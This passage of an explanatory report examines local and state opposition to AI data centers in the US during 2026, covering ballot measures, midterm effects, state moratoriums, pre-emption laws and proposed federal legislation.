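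Conserve Ohio has also asked state legislators to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. Opponents in most other states would have to rely on legislators too, because only 23 states allow citizens to put measures on the ballot, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy.

### Did data centers move votes for candidates?

Democrats made large gains in November, which some commentators partly credited to opposition to data centers. Mound City Messenger's *Will Anti-Data Center Sentiment Impact Upcoming Local Races?* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this opposition a key factor in many races, especially in Texas. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers".

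More than half of midterm voters said in a national poll that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote, Miller reports. The poll doesn't show how many votes the issue changed, since someone who always votes Democratic can sincerely call it crucial. It also doesn't separate opponents of data centers from people who want more of them. The question combined data centers with AI, which some voters may have cared about for other reasons.

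The effect of any one issue is hard to isolate in an election that moved so strongly toward Democrats. By November 5, they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, while Republicans had made no net gains in any chamber, according to Bonatesta. Democrats won the Texas House and both chambers in New Hampshire, which has little data center development. They would probably have gained many seats in places with data center fights even if nobody there had cared about the issue.

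A better test would compare places with data center fights to similar places without them. A November 2026 analysis of rural counties by the Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, found mixed effects. This is weak support for the idea that data centers decided the midterms, but voters may still have felt strongly about the issue. A data center can't shift votes between two candidates who both oppose it, and many rural voters may have been willing to reject a data center but not to leave their party over one.

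Ballot measures let voters oppose data centers without voting against their party. A Republican in Piqua could vote to ban data centers, recall the mayor and still choose Republicans for every other office. That may be why the issue's effect is clear in local votes but hard to find in races between the parties.

### States that tried to pause construction

Local victories may not lead to a national one, because states can overrule local governments, whether to block data centers or to allow them. Maine came close to adopting the first statewide moratorium in April 2026. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped approvals of data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. She said she supported a moratorium in principle but objected that the bill did not exempt a project that many local people wanted at a former paper mill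 in Jay.

The veto complicates the local-control argument against data centers. A statewide moratorium stops towns from accepting a data center, just as a pre-emption law stops them from refusing one. By Rabb's argument, residents of Monterey Park have a strong claim to refuse a project in their own city but no obvious claim to refuse one for Jay.

Opponents in Maine went back to local government after the veto. In November, local voters approved three six-month moratoriums and a partial ban. These apply only in the places that adopted them, so a developer can still look elsewhere in Maine.

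By August, two much larger states had acted, New York with a statewide moratorium and Texas with a pause on permits. The Information mentioned both in the headline of its report on the spread of local bans. These measures are a greater obstacle to developers than any county's ban because a company can't avoid them by moving to the next county. Texas is the more surprising of the two because it is a Republican state with one of the country's largest data center markets. But both measures are temporary, and stopping permits has little effect on projects that already have them.

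### How pre-emption works

West Virginia, by contrast, passed a law in 2025, House Bill 2014, that prevents counties and cities from using zoning, noise or other local rules to restrict certain large data centers. County boards therefore cannot block these projects, even when residents oppose them. The law also gives the host county only about 30 percent of the property tax from such a project and sends most of the rest to the state, so the county loses much of the money that could have compensated neighbors.

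Even without a new state law, local governments may be unable to restrict data centers because the state never gave them the power. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning authority. In February 2026, commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a moratorium on data centers. Residents had a tangible harm and a concrete goal, and were already fighting the noise from a cryptocurrency mine in the county. But State Senator Paul Bettencourt warned that counties had no legal power to adopt a moratorium, and the commissioners voted it down 3–2.

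State pre-emption removes only the fourth step of Rabb's argument, local power. Opponents then have to persuade a majority of state legislators, most of whom represent other places. A campaign that can fill a county hearing with 900 people may have much less influence in the state capitol. Developers also benefit because they can lobby one legislature instead of hundreds of councils.

State laws that override local data center bans have probably become harder to pass. When West Virginia adopted its pre-emption law in the spring of 2025, American voters still favored a data center in their area by about two to one, according to Change Research. By the end of 2026, a legislator who voted for such a law would be taking the unpopular side in most districts. State leaders can also advance projects without a general pre-emption law, as Utah's did when they backed Stratos through a state development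 authority.

### The argument moves to Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards on AI. Their goal is broader than that of most local campaigns, since counties usually pause applications to write rules on noise, water or land use, not to control AI itself.

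The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, whose administration strongly supports building data centers. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. The midterms may still bring the industry more scrutiny. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, as saying that technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

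The federal government supports data centers but doesn't control zoning, which limits what it can do about local refusals. Congress could restrict local power, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which forbids local governments to refuse a cell tower because of the health effects of its radio signals if the tower meets federal standards. A similar law for data centers would threaten the whole local movement. However, when Trump ordered advisers in December 2025 to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, he told them not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

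Some Republicans in Washington share the opponents' concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was worried about the spread of data centers and their effect on electricity rates. In February 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to protect households from those costs. The bill is narrower than a national moratorium and addresses the concern that Republicans and Democrats share most clearly in polls.

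The issue is becoming more partisan in national politics, where Trump promotes data centers, the best-known supporters of a moratorium are on the left, and Democrats like Brown use it against Republicans. Polls also show a wider gap between the parties. State governments are less clearly divided by party, since a Democratic governor vetoed Maine's moratorium and Republican Texas paused permits. Local voters are even less divided by party. About four in five voters in both Wilmington and Joliet rejected data centers, though their counties supported different candidates for president.
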